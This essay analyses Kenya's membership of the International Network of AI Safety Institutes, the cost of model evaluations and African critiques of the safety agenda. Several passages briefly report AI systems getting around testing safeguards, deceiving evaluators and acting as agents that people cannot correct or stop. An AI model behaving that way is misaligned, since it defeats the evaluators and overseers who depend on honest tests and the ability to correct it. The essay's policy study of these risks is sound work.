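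The committee missed its target of finishing by June 2026. In September, Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the ministry's ICT security directorate, said the policy was still at the draft validation stage (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). Public participation will begin only after the principal secretary and the cabinet secretary approve the draft. Kata was speaking at a presentation of the International AI Safety Report at Daystar University in Nairobi. The university's vice-chancellor, Laban Ayiro, said there that private universities had expertise the government was not using, and warned that consulting "a hall of people who lack knowledge in AI" would produce only obvious answers.

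Kenya has no dedicated AI law. The most relevant statute is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the credit example from the first section, a Kenyan borrower could invoke that right if the bank had relied on its model alone. Prosecutors can apply the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 to some misuse of AI. The technology industry strongly opposed a 2023 bill to create a Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society, and Parliament has not enacted it.

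The Communications Authority, the telecoms regulator, also has a sandbox for supervised trials of new products. A trial could show how an AI service treats Kenyan customers, but it would reveal little about the underlying model's dangerous capabilities.

### Diplomacy beyond the Network

Kenya has a substantial record at the UN, but Kenyan coverage has inflated it. The UN's record contradicts the claim in The Standard that Kenya co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact. According to the UN's *Global Digital Compact* page, the president of the General Assembly gave that role to the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden in October 2022, and Zambia later replaced Rwanda.

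Kenya proposed the AI resolution of the UN Environment Assembly's seventh session, which was held in Nairobi in December 2025. Opoku calls it the UN's first resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. It instructs the UN Environment Programme to report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts. Okolo and Raji judge inclusion by whether a country helped to start an agreement, and by that test the resolution is Kenya's strongest achievement.

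Opoku writes that the report will cover energy and water use, demand for minerals and electronic waste, but The Standard reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced negotiators to remove references to water and energy consumption. Both could be right if the assembly gave the UN programme a broad instruction without naming those two subjects. The Standard's article also contains the mistake about the Compact, so its account is worth checking against the adopted text.

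On 21 September 2026, the day before the UN General Assembly's general debate, Ruto joined other leaders in asking for stronger control of frontier AI models. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens with the benefits of AI, then turns to "serious risks to safety and security". The leaders point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards.

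They made three proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in different regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

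Kenya has a direct interest in the second and third proposals. It lacks the evaluation capacity that the leaders want to spread, and a UN institution would probably give it a say alongside every other member state. But the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Nick Moes, who heads the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, welcomed the statement but said that governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources to it.

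The Hindustan Times counts 22 signatories, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, so at least half of the Network's ten members supported the statement. Britain and France were not on the list. Nor were the United States, which founded the Network, and China, which founded WAICO, so Ruto had taken a position on frontier AI that neither founder had endorsed.

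On the same day, Ruto and Stubb co-chaired a meeting of an AI coalition of "middle powers" in New York. Ruto argued that countries should pool capabilities where scale is essential but keep national control where accountability requires it. "AI governance must be globally shaped, not globally imposed," he said, according to KBC's *Ruto calls for stronger global cooperation on AI*. He wanted the UN to remain at the centre. Kenya is also preparing a declaration on AI safety with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

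Joining WAICO would be consistent with this approach. If Kenya's signature is confirmed, it will belong to both the Network, where governments compare test methods, and WAICO, which promises training and capacity building on a larger scale. The Network's mission statement does not bar members from joining other organisations. Kenyan officials could learn from both groups and might carry ideas between them, since they have no other known member in common.

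WAICO membership would also give Kenya more meetings to staff. CSIS warned in 2024, before WAICO and the UN Dialogue existed, that international AI initiatives were already competing for the time of the few officials with relevant expertise. If WAICO drafts technical guidelines that differ from the Network's methods, Kenya will need technical staff to judge which are better, and it seems to lack them. For now, a WAICO signature would have little practical effect, since there is no sign that Kenya has ratified the agreement.

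### Praise and criticism

Opoku calls Kenya's record since 2024 a "masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning", and Brookings calls the country a key player in AI governance and safety. Much of this praise is fair. Kenya has a seat that no other African government holds, it proposed a UN resolution that passed, and its president has co-chaired a meeting on AI with a European head of state. According to Opoku, only 16 African countries had a national AI strategy by July 2025, and Kenya was the sixteenth.

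He also argues that Kenya differs from most of Africa in coordination, not resources. A dedicated envoy is cheap compared with a laboratory, and other governments could copy the idea. But coordination explains Kenya's lead over its neighbours better than it explains Kenya's position inside the Network, where most other members have evaluators and budgets as well as diplomats.

Opoku writes that global positioning "without domestic foundation is hollow" and believes that Kenya understood this, but the dates suggest that its diplomacy has run ahead of its domestic capacity. Kenya took its seat in November 2024 and adopted a strategy in March 2025. By September 2026 it still had only a draft policy, with no AI law and no visible testing institute. Some of the recognition that Opoku cites, such as Thigo's place on two annual lists of influential officials, is evidence of the envoy's reputation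 and suggests that much depends on one person. It has little to do with the state's ability to evaluate a model.

Opoku's comparison with M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, has a similar weakness. In his view, regulators let that new technology grow while researchers documented its effects, and Kenya is doing the same with AI. But M-Pesa was a Kenyan company's product and ran in Kenya, where regulators and economists could watch it. Foreign companies build the frontier models, and a Kenyan evaluator would need their permission to test most of them before release.

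Kenya still had reasons to take the seat before it had an institute. The founders had published no rules of admission, and a government that waited until it had an institute might have found the group closed. Membership could also help Kenya attract the money and training it needs to build one. There are early signs of outside interest, including a cooperation agreement with the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, but the agreement named no specific projects for immediate work, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Almost two years after he took Kenya's seat in San Francisco, Thigo said one purpose of the agreement was to strengthen Kenya's "capacity to participate in the evaluation and governance of these technologies", according to Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026).

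## The view that skills and money decide who joins

Kenya is the only one of the Network's ten members without an institute or office for testing. That the other nine have one suggests that membership depends largely on technical capacity. A group that compares test methods needs members that run tests, and few governments can. If two institutes disagree about how many attempts to allow a model, each can run the test both ways and compare the results. A government without evaluators can only listen, since it has no results to share and cannot judge whether another member's method is sound. On this view, nobody had to exclude Nigeria or Peru, because they would have had little to do as members.

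*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, uses this reasoning to propose two tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body would be core members with full decision-making powers. Countries with only a "nascent focus on AI safety" would be associate members with access to selected resources. The Network lists its members without ranking them. If it adopted these tiers, Kenya would probably drop to the second.

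### What a test costs

Evaluators need technical, operational and domain expertise to assess a complete AI system, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). Engineers connect the model to its tools and keep the test running. Domain experts, such as virologists or network-security specialists, write the tasks and judge answers that software cannot score.

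Expert judgement is slow, and evaluators must pay for it again with each new model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a mathematics project called First Proof, whose organisers tested four AI systems on ten problems. They needed thirty expert referees to grade the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each.

Computing is easier to price. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on a site where developers share AI models, lists the costs of common benchmarks. The expensive ones test agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. One run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce twenty research papers, costs about $9,500. One leaderboard project spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine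 benchmarks. Running each test eight times, to check how stable the scores are, would cost about $320,000. The article includes AI safety institutes among the groups that run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability.

Frontier tests can be larger still. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for. Hugging Face lists Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At those rates, 100 million tokens would cost between $1,500 and $7,500.

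Some tests also need costly materials. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports shortages that a larger budget would not fix. Some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and many share a single connection with a cap on its use. They depend on the developers' goodwill for this limited access.

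An institute that keeps attack tools or data on biological weapons needs secure rooms and computers. Their cost depends on what the institute tests, and an institute that tested only language performance could do without most of them. Attending meetings is less expensive, and a delegate from Nairobi could probably go to each Network meeting for a few thousand dollars. The larger constraint is the time of the few officials who follow the subject.

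### One benchmark, priced

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published a detailed account of what it costs to run one benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. The benchmark tests mathematics, not safety, but an institute that gave an agent long and difficult tasks would have similar kinds of costs.

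Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt at each of 68 problems. An attempt ends when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, so one model's run can cost at most $20,400 before salaries. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247, and ran out of budget on the other 66, so its run cost about $20,265. All five models together could have cost up to $102,000, and eight repetitions would bring that to $816,000.

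The benchmark saves money on referees because models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Building it still took expert work. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the problems from 652 open ones. Other people had already translated 50 of the 68 statements into Lean. Epoch AI used AI to translate the rest, and Bloom reviewed the results.

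Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. The model solved three more problems, and each successful attempt cost between $363 and $1,384, which is above the benchmark's limit. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI does not count the extra solutions towards the model's score, but they show how much a spending limit can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. An evaluator with $20,000 would have found two problems that the model could solve, rather than the five it would have found with eleven times as much.

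The problems also become less useful as tests once they are solved. By 29 October 2026, two months after Bloom chose them, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The solutions may appear in later models' training data, and evaluators will then have to leave those problems out, so an institute cannot buy one set of tests and use it for years.

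*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. If that continued for a year and the evaluator set no spending limit, a $20,400 test would cost between $61,200 and $367,200. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, testing whether a model can do what the best models could do a year earlier might cost only $2,040 to $4,080.

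The rising price supports the view that only rich governments can keep up with the frontier, but the falling price helps a government that can accept a delay. Kenya might reasonably wait until a capability is cheap enough to spread widely before paying to test for it, though it would then learn of a danger later than Britain would.

### Budgets and staff

Official funding figures for the institutes are scattered and hard to compare. *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives £240 million in new funding for Britain's institute. Even spread over five years, that would be £48 million a year. According to the personal website veda.ng, CSIS estimated in October 2024 that most institutes had around $10 million a year and Britain's about £50 million. The figures below for Canada, Singapore, South Korea and India come from *AI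 Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web page that lists Australia's institute and so must date from November 2025 or later.

| Country | Budget | Date of budget figure | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million, period unclear | 2025 | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Osborne Clarke; veda.ng |
| United States | About $10 million a year, if CSIS's general estimate applies | 2024 | No reliable figure | veda.ng |
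| Canada | C$50 million over five years | From 2024 | No reliable figure | *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | Undated | No reliable figure | *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| South Korea | No reliable figure | None | More than 30 (undated) | *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
| India | ₹20 crore (200 million rupees), period unclear | 2025 | No reliable figure | *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
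| Kenya | None known | None | None known | None |

The unsigned page is a weak source. It lists South Korea's institute as having thirty or more employees but a budget of only 10 to 20 million won a year (roughly $7,000 to $14,000), which is too little to pay even one of them. Its figures for Canada and Singapore are more believable because both come to about $7 million or $8 million a year, which fits the CSIS estimate.

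If these amounts are roughly right, Britain's budget is a poor guide to the cost of taking part, since Canada and Singapore do so on a fraction of it. India's budget is smaller still, at a little over $2 million, which would cover about a hundred runs of the Erdős benchmark and leave nothing for staff to run them.

A small institute probably spends more on salaries than on computing. With 20 to 30 employees, as the more established institutes had in 2024, a budget of $10 million a year comes to $330,000 to $500,000 per employee, which also has to cover computing, offices and all other expenses. Running one model on the Erdős benchmark costs less than one employee's share of the budget for a month. Computing costs more than salaries only when an institute tests many models and repeats each test, as the British institute does.

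Most middle-income governments can afford a few million dollars a year if they consider the work important. For Kenya, the need to pay every year is a bigger difficulty than the amount, because foreign donors finance most of its AI research. An institute also has few people it can hire as evaluators.

### Where the computers and researchers are

The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, according to a 2025 count that Okolo and Raji cite. The count is only a rough measure of who can train or test a large model, because it doesn't show how many AI chips the data centres contain. They also cite 2024 figures showing that 37 per cent of Africans used the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide.

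An evaluator in Nairobi can rent computers abroad if there are too few locally. Hugging Face assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would cost $480 a day and could run a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint test. Some newer open models need more chips. Low internet use is a more serious obstacle. It makes test material in local languages harder to gather, because people who are not online produce little digital text.

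Evaluators are harder to hire than computers are to rent. The best-known estimate of emigration, which Okolo and Raji take from the think tank MacroPolo, is that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers had moved abroad. The estimate dates from 2023, before much of the recent hiring by AI companies, and covers the whole world, so it does not show how many left Africa. A 2021 study, by contrast, counted Lagos, Johannesburg, Bangalore and São Paulo among the emerging centres of AI work. Both are too old to show how many capable evaluators a developing country could recruit today.

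Okolo and Raji write that employers in poorer countries struggle to keep their staff because large companies in rich countries pay more and offer better equipment. This is probably still true. In Kenya, public employers also compete with foreign companies' laboratories in Nairobi. But the country trains people who could do the work. Thiga writes that Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, north of Nairobi, has moved from applying existing tools to researching new machine-learning methods. A public institute would need only a few dozen such people, though it would have to pay them enough to stay.

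### Cheaper ways to test

Members of the Network have questioned how much money an evaluator needs. In a February 2026 post on open questions, UK AISI asked what evaluators should prioritise, given that they "do not have unlimited finances, people and time". France's institute, INESIA, answered in July with a paper called *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* INESIA's advice to settle the purpose of a test first and begin with light testing comes from this paper. According to UK AISI, the paper covers shortages of time, computing, access and expertise, and asks evaluators to state the limits of the work in their report.

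A small institute could first test a new model on a few dozen tasks in Swahili, for instance, and spend heavily only if the model gave dangerous advice more readily than it did in English. This method suits older benchmarks well, in which a model answers fixed questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing for some of them to between 1/100 and 1/200 of the original amount and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

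The cost of agent tests is harder to reduce. The best methods so far cut it to between a little under a third and a half of the original. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance, so its work is moving towards the tests that are hardest to do cheaply.

Light testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular attack once in a hundred attempts. An evaluator who allows 20 attempts has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no successes, and would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The British institute has found that fixed budgets can systematically understate what agents can do, especially newer agents. The French advice is therefore safer for common failures, such as poor answers in Swahili, than for rare and serious ones.

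Free software can reduce the cost of testing without a fixed cut in the number of attempts. The British institute publishes a tool called optstop, which tracks the uncertainty in a score and stops a test once further attempts would add little. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. An institute that had planned few attempts would save less. When a model's success rate appears to be below 1 per cent, the tool requires more data before it stops, so rare dangers remain expensive to test.

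An institute can test open-weight models, whose weights are published, without the developer's permission. If it runs one on rented computers, it has no usage cap and does not need to stay on good terms with the developer. It can also repeat a test months later on exactly the same model, which a developer's online service may not allow. These tests would also be directly useful to a country whose firms and ministries build on open models. But the most capable models are usually closed, and a test of a published model comes too late to influence its release. An institute that tested only open models could contribute to the Network's work on methods, as the first joint test showed, but it would have little first-hand knowledge of the newest dangers.

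A government could also hire someone else to do the testing. NAAIMES (2026), the Network's first guidance document, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Kenya would then need a few officials who could commission a test and judge the result, but no laboratory. The firms it hired would still face the short deadlines and shared connections that Axios describes.

### Membership before capacity

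The order of events is a more serious problem for this view than the cost of a test. When the founders met in November 2024, several of them had barely begun to build an institute. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an early survey by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, left out Australia, Canada and South Korea because they had announced too little about their plans. The Canadian and Korean institutes opened the same month the founders met. France inaugurated its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, and Australia created its own in November 2025, a year after it joined. At least three of the ten founders, France, Australia and Kenya, therefore joined without an institute.

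Defenders of the view can reply that France could already evaluate AI systems before it set up INESIA. INESIA brings together four existing public bodies, and one of them, the measurement laboratory LNE, had specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations, in language, images and robotics. Other founders could reasonably expect France to produce evaluators quickly. Australia's delay is harder to explain this way, since it too had money and universities to draw on. Kenya had no public laboratory with a comparable record, so the founders must have admitted it for some other reason, or because of what it might build later.

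Membership can also help a country acquire skills. The British institute runs a platform on which "invited international partners" can carry out standard tests, so an invited government would not have to build its own system first, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, add that in international meetings countries learn about risks that others would not disclose elsewhere. They describe Africa as excluded from the Network, although Kenya was a founding member. Their argument still supports Kenya's decision to join early. They also note that recent plans for national AI governance run for 12 to 24 months or more, so a country that waited until its institute was finished could go without these benefits for a year or longer.

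How much of this help depends on membership is less certain. The British institute offers optstop for free, along with Inspect, the evaluation software on which Epoch AI built its mathematics test. Epoch AI has also published its problems and test software. An engineer in Lagos can use all of these as easily as one in Nairobi. Members may also get practice in joint tests and conversation with people who have made the same mistakes. Kenya has been a member for almost two years without setting up an institute, so membership alone has not been enough.

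The view also fails to explain some absences. China has leading AI companies and India has announced its own institute, but neither is a member. A shortage of skills and money may be enough to explain why Laos or Lesotho has no seat, but it cannot explain why China has none. If skills and money decided membership, we would also expect Kenya to have no seat.

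## The view that developing countries need a different safety agenda

A government that could afford an institute might still decide that the Network runs the wrong tests. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, makes the fullest recent case that African countries need a different AI safety agenda. She also sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, so her views may have some influence in Nairobi.

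Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm. AI safety institutes test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, deceive its evaluators or act unsafely on its own. Orembo accepts that these model risks deserve attention, but she argues that many of the harms Africans already experience are deployment risks, which depend on the setting. Her examples include a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, a welfare system with no appeal, and credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance. She concludes that Africa needs institutions that can produce safety evidence from African settings, and that representation in existing bodies will not be enough.

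Orembo's argument depends on what she calls a safe background. Suppose a company publishes a report showing that its system treats some customers unfairly. In a country with an active press, a data protection authority and working courts, a journalist may write about it, the authority may investigate and a customer may sue. Where these institutions are weak, the same report may change nothing. Safety measures such as risk tiers and voluntary commitments rely on other people to act on them, and Orembo thinks their designers often assume those people will be there.

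Her account of the institutes is right about their priorities but slightly oversimplified. Singapore's institute has written about testing complete systems as well as models, and the Network's joint tests have covered several languages. The premise about African harms is plausible, but she supports it with examples and doesn't count how often each kind of harm occurs, which would require the records she says are missing.

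### A loan application, step by step

The credit example shows what a frontier evaluation can miss. A hypothetical lender in Nairobi uses a general-purpose model to score loan applications. An institute has already tested the model for dangerous capabilities and found nothing alarming. The lender connects it to payslips, bank statements and credit histories. A market trader who earns cash has none of these, and the system treats the missing records as a sign of risk.

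Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them with payslips and half without, and that 90 per cent of each group would repay. The lender approves 400 applicants with payslips and only 50 without. If the people it approves are typical of their groups, 405 of the 450 borrowers repay, and the lender concludes from this 90 per cent repayment rate that the system works. But it has refused 450 people without payslips, about 405 of whom would have repaid, and it never learns this because it never lent to them.

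The frontier evaluation took place before the lender chose its records or decided how to handle missing ones, so more attempts or better elicitation would not have revealed the problem. An auditor would need the lender's application files, which would show approval rates of 80 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for the other. To find out whether the gap was justified, the auditor could ask the lender to make loans to a random sample of the people it had refused and see how many repaid. The lender would have to cooperate, and the model's developer could do little to help.

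The example doesn't require a frontier model, though. A lender could exclude the same traders with a simple formula, and a financial regulator seems better placed than an AI safety institute to detect this. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that governments can deal with bias largely by applying existing human rights norms and product liability laws. He thinks the global gap is the lack of red lines, above all for AI that people could not control or contain.

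Orembo's point about the safe background answers this well, because existing law protects people only if they can use it. Kenya's Data Protection Act already restricts fully automated decisions, but the trader must first learn that software refused the loan, then find the time and money to complain. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well a country's courts and regulators work. Where they work badly, a government might help the trader more by paying for investigators at its data protection office than by founding an institute to test models.

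### What governments said in Geneva

Orembo wrote her essay three weeks after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres argued there that safety will spread with the technology if countries align how they test AI and assign responsibility. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

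She also complains that the safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible and did not address the definition of safety. The official programme supports this, as the United Nations called the session "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". But it placed human rights, transparency and human oversight under a separate theme, and capacity-building under another, so some of the harms she has in mind belonged to other sessions.

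Her account of three speakers can be compared with the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial transcript of the session produced by speech-recognition software. Pakistan's delegate said that a small number of states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI, through national safety institutes and frameworks "in which most of the world has no voice". The delegate said that safety depends on context and wanted the UN to develop norms for it. The delegate also said that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess", and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise so that developing countries could check safety claims themselves.

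Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the session. She said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks evaluators measure and which languages they test.

Orembo's account of South Africa's statement is harder to check. Orembo writes that the delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, but these words are not in the transcript. The delegate did ask for more inclusive governance and warned that governance might otherwise reinforce existing inequalities. That warning comes abruptly after a remark about defence, so the transcription software may have dropped a passage. The closest match to Orembo's wording came from Bangladesh's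 delegate, who wanted standards to reflect "diverse development realities".

Most of these complaints are about who does the testing. Pakistan did not dismiss tests for cyberattacks, and Bangladesh listed cyber threats and the poisoning of training data alongside bias and discrimination. Brazil came closest to Orembo's position. Its delegate said safe AI was a political, social and developmental challenge as well as a technical one, and named credit, health care and public services among the areas where people must keep final control. Even so, the speeches are better evidence that developing countries want a larger role in testing than that they want to test for different risks.

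Other contributors to the Dialogue did ask for a different agenda. The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue". It saw the main danger as dependence on foreign systems, including some that companies have trained on a country's own data. In the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil-society coalition asked governments to agree on "AI red lines". Chesterman uses the same phrase for uncontrollable systems, but the coalition wants to rule out uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or social well-being. A government could therefore support "red lines" without having decided which meaning it intended.

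More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, did not separate rich governments from poor ones, so the ranking cannot show that developing countries in particular care less about safety. Capacity-building can also include safety work, such as training people to test models.

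The co-chairs' conclusions were closer to the South Centre's concerns than to those of the AI safety institutes. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: the promise and wider effects of AI, divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights (especially children's), and international cooperation. None is specifically about dangerous capabilities. Orembo's criticism that the global agenda measures one category of risk and overlooks others therefore applies much more to the institutes than to the UN.

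### The African Union's list of risks

African governments had already adopted a list of AI risks. The African Union's executive council endorsed a continental strategy in July 2024, four months before the Network's founders met. Minimising risks is one of five focus areas in the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which is non-binding. Okolo and Raji describe its four categories of risk:

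- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies.
- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and failures to protect personal data.
- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality, unequal access to AI and problems with intellectual property.
- Risks to African values include misinformation, damage to human rights and democracy, and the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity.

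A laboratory test of a model's capabilities would reveal little about most of these. Bias is a partial exception, since evaluators can measure some of it in the model itself. The strategy attributes bias partly to training data that usually come from developed countries, in a passage that Windhoek Express' *AI a double-edged sword for Africa* quotes. The environmental category fits neither half of Orembo's distinction, because a data centre can use up a town's water even if its models are harmless and nobody in the town uses them.

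The categories support Orembo's claim that African priorities differ from those of the institutes, but African officials have also raised security concerns. The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy*, circulated for validation in May 2024, mentioned cyber threats, deepfakes and risks in military settings, and said that advanced AI systems could make emerging risks harder to address.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a later report by African researchers and practitioners, brings the two agendas closer together. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, much as the International AI Safety Report does, but lists different risks under each heading, as the table shows. The table's entries for the international report come from its lead writer's speech in Geneva.

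| Type of risk | International AI Safety Report | *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks, help with biological and other serious weapons | Deepfakes and disinformation, surveillance, cybercrime, online gender-based violence |
| Malfunction | AI agents that people cannot correct or stop | Bias, unreliable models trained on Western data |
| Systemic risks | Changes to work, information and relations between people and states | Job losses in outsourcing, pressure on the environment, electronic waste |

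Both reports cover cybercrime and cyberattacks, as well as effects on work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes cybercrime as already growing. Researchers who use the same three headings could compare their findings even if they would prioritize different risks.

### Dangers that cross borders

Cyberattacks are also the best reason for a developing country to care about tests of frontier models. If a new model can find and exploit software flaws, an attacker in one country can use it against a hospital or ministry in another, even if the victim's government never bought the model or allowed it into the country. Credit scoring is different because a national regulator can inspect or forbid it.

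AI-assisted attacks may do the most harm in states with weak defences, which often have fewer specialists to repair vulnerable systems and restore services. Kenya also depends heavily on mobile money, so a successful attack on a payment service could stop many people from buying food or paying wages. Orembo's argument about the safe background applies here too, because a country without strong institutions has less protection against model risks as well as deployment risks. Greater harm to poorer states is still a prediction, since nobody has shown that AI-assisted attacks have harmed them more so far.

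Governments have had more reason to take this danger seriously since Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. By the middle of that year, Chesterman saw signs that concern about cybersecurity was making governments more willing to consider red lines. In Geneva, the International AI Safety Report's lead writer said laboratory studies and real incidents now showed that frontier risks were more than speculation.

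But a country can benefit from a test that another country runs. If the British institute finds a dangerous capability and persuades the developer to fix it, Kenyans benefit as much as Britons. A small government could reasonably leave the expensive frontier tests to others and spend its own money defending its networks.

This works only if governments receive the warnings. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the Geneva session that countries have no shared system for reporting AI incidents, and that regulators may not learn from a failure in another country. Members of the Network at least have regular contact with the institutes that find such problems. Governments outside it may have to wait for a public report, which attackers may also read.

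### Stake and leverage

Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, an AI safety group in Nairobi, made a broader argument in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). They considered AI systems that could outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position. Assuming that such systems might cause a global catastrophe, they asked whether countries in the global south could do anything about it. Most researchers had concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. As one sign of this, the paper cited job advertisements from Open Philanthropy, then the leading funder in the field, which preferred candidates who specialised in policy in those places or in Britain.

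They argued that some global south countries could have considerable influence, mainly citing India, Brazil and high-income Singapore. A country's domestic rules would matter if it built supercomputers that could train highly capable AI, or hosted important data centres that rented out computing power. Its rules would also matter if developers kept releasing powerful open models, because people in the country could then train the models further. The last technical route to influence was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Countries that supplied many of the raters could regulate their work.

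Abungu and colleagues also made a diplomatic argument. Developing countries had helped to shape earlier international rules, partly through how they framed the issues. In disputes over patents, they had argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property. In climate talks, some had argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues suggested that if these governments came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, they might resist rules that slowed it down.

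Some of the technical routes look weaker three years later. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by the time they wrote. But according to Bogantes Zamora's figures, the United States now has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has another 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. She also said that Africa attracted 3 per cent of the world's data-centre investment in 2024. Developers now make more use of feedback from other AI models and of tasks that software can score, which probably reduces the leverage of countries that supply human raters.

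The argument about open models is still strong. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and any company or criminal group with enough computing power can modify the model, whatever country it is in. International efforts to control such models would therefore need cooperation from many more governments than the ten in the Network.

Developing countries also have more diplomatic openings than they did in 2023, including the UN Dialogue and WAICO. The South Centre insists that AI is first a development issue, which resembles the story the authors worried about, although it asks for inclusive governance and does not oppose safety rules. But Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it, and none of the forums can overrule them.

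### One budget or two?

Rich governments can afford to pursue both agendas. Seema Malhotra, a British foreign office minister, described to the Geneva session the British institute's work on advanced AI and a separate development programme, under which Britain supports 13 AI laboratories and plans tools in more than 40 African languages. But under this arrangement Britain does the testing, and its partner countries receive help with applications.

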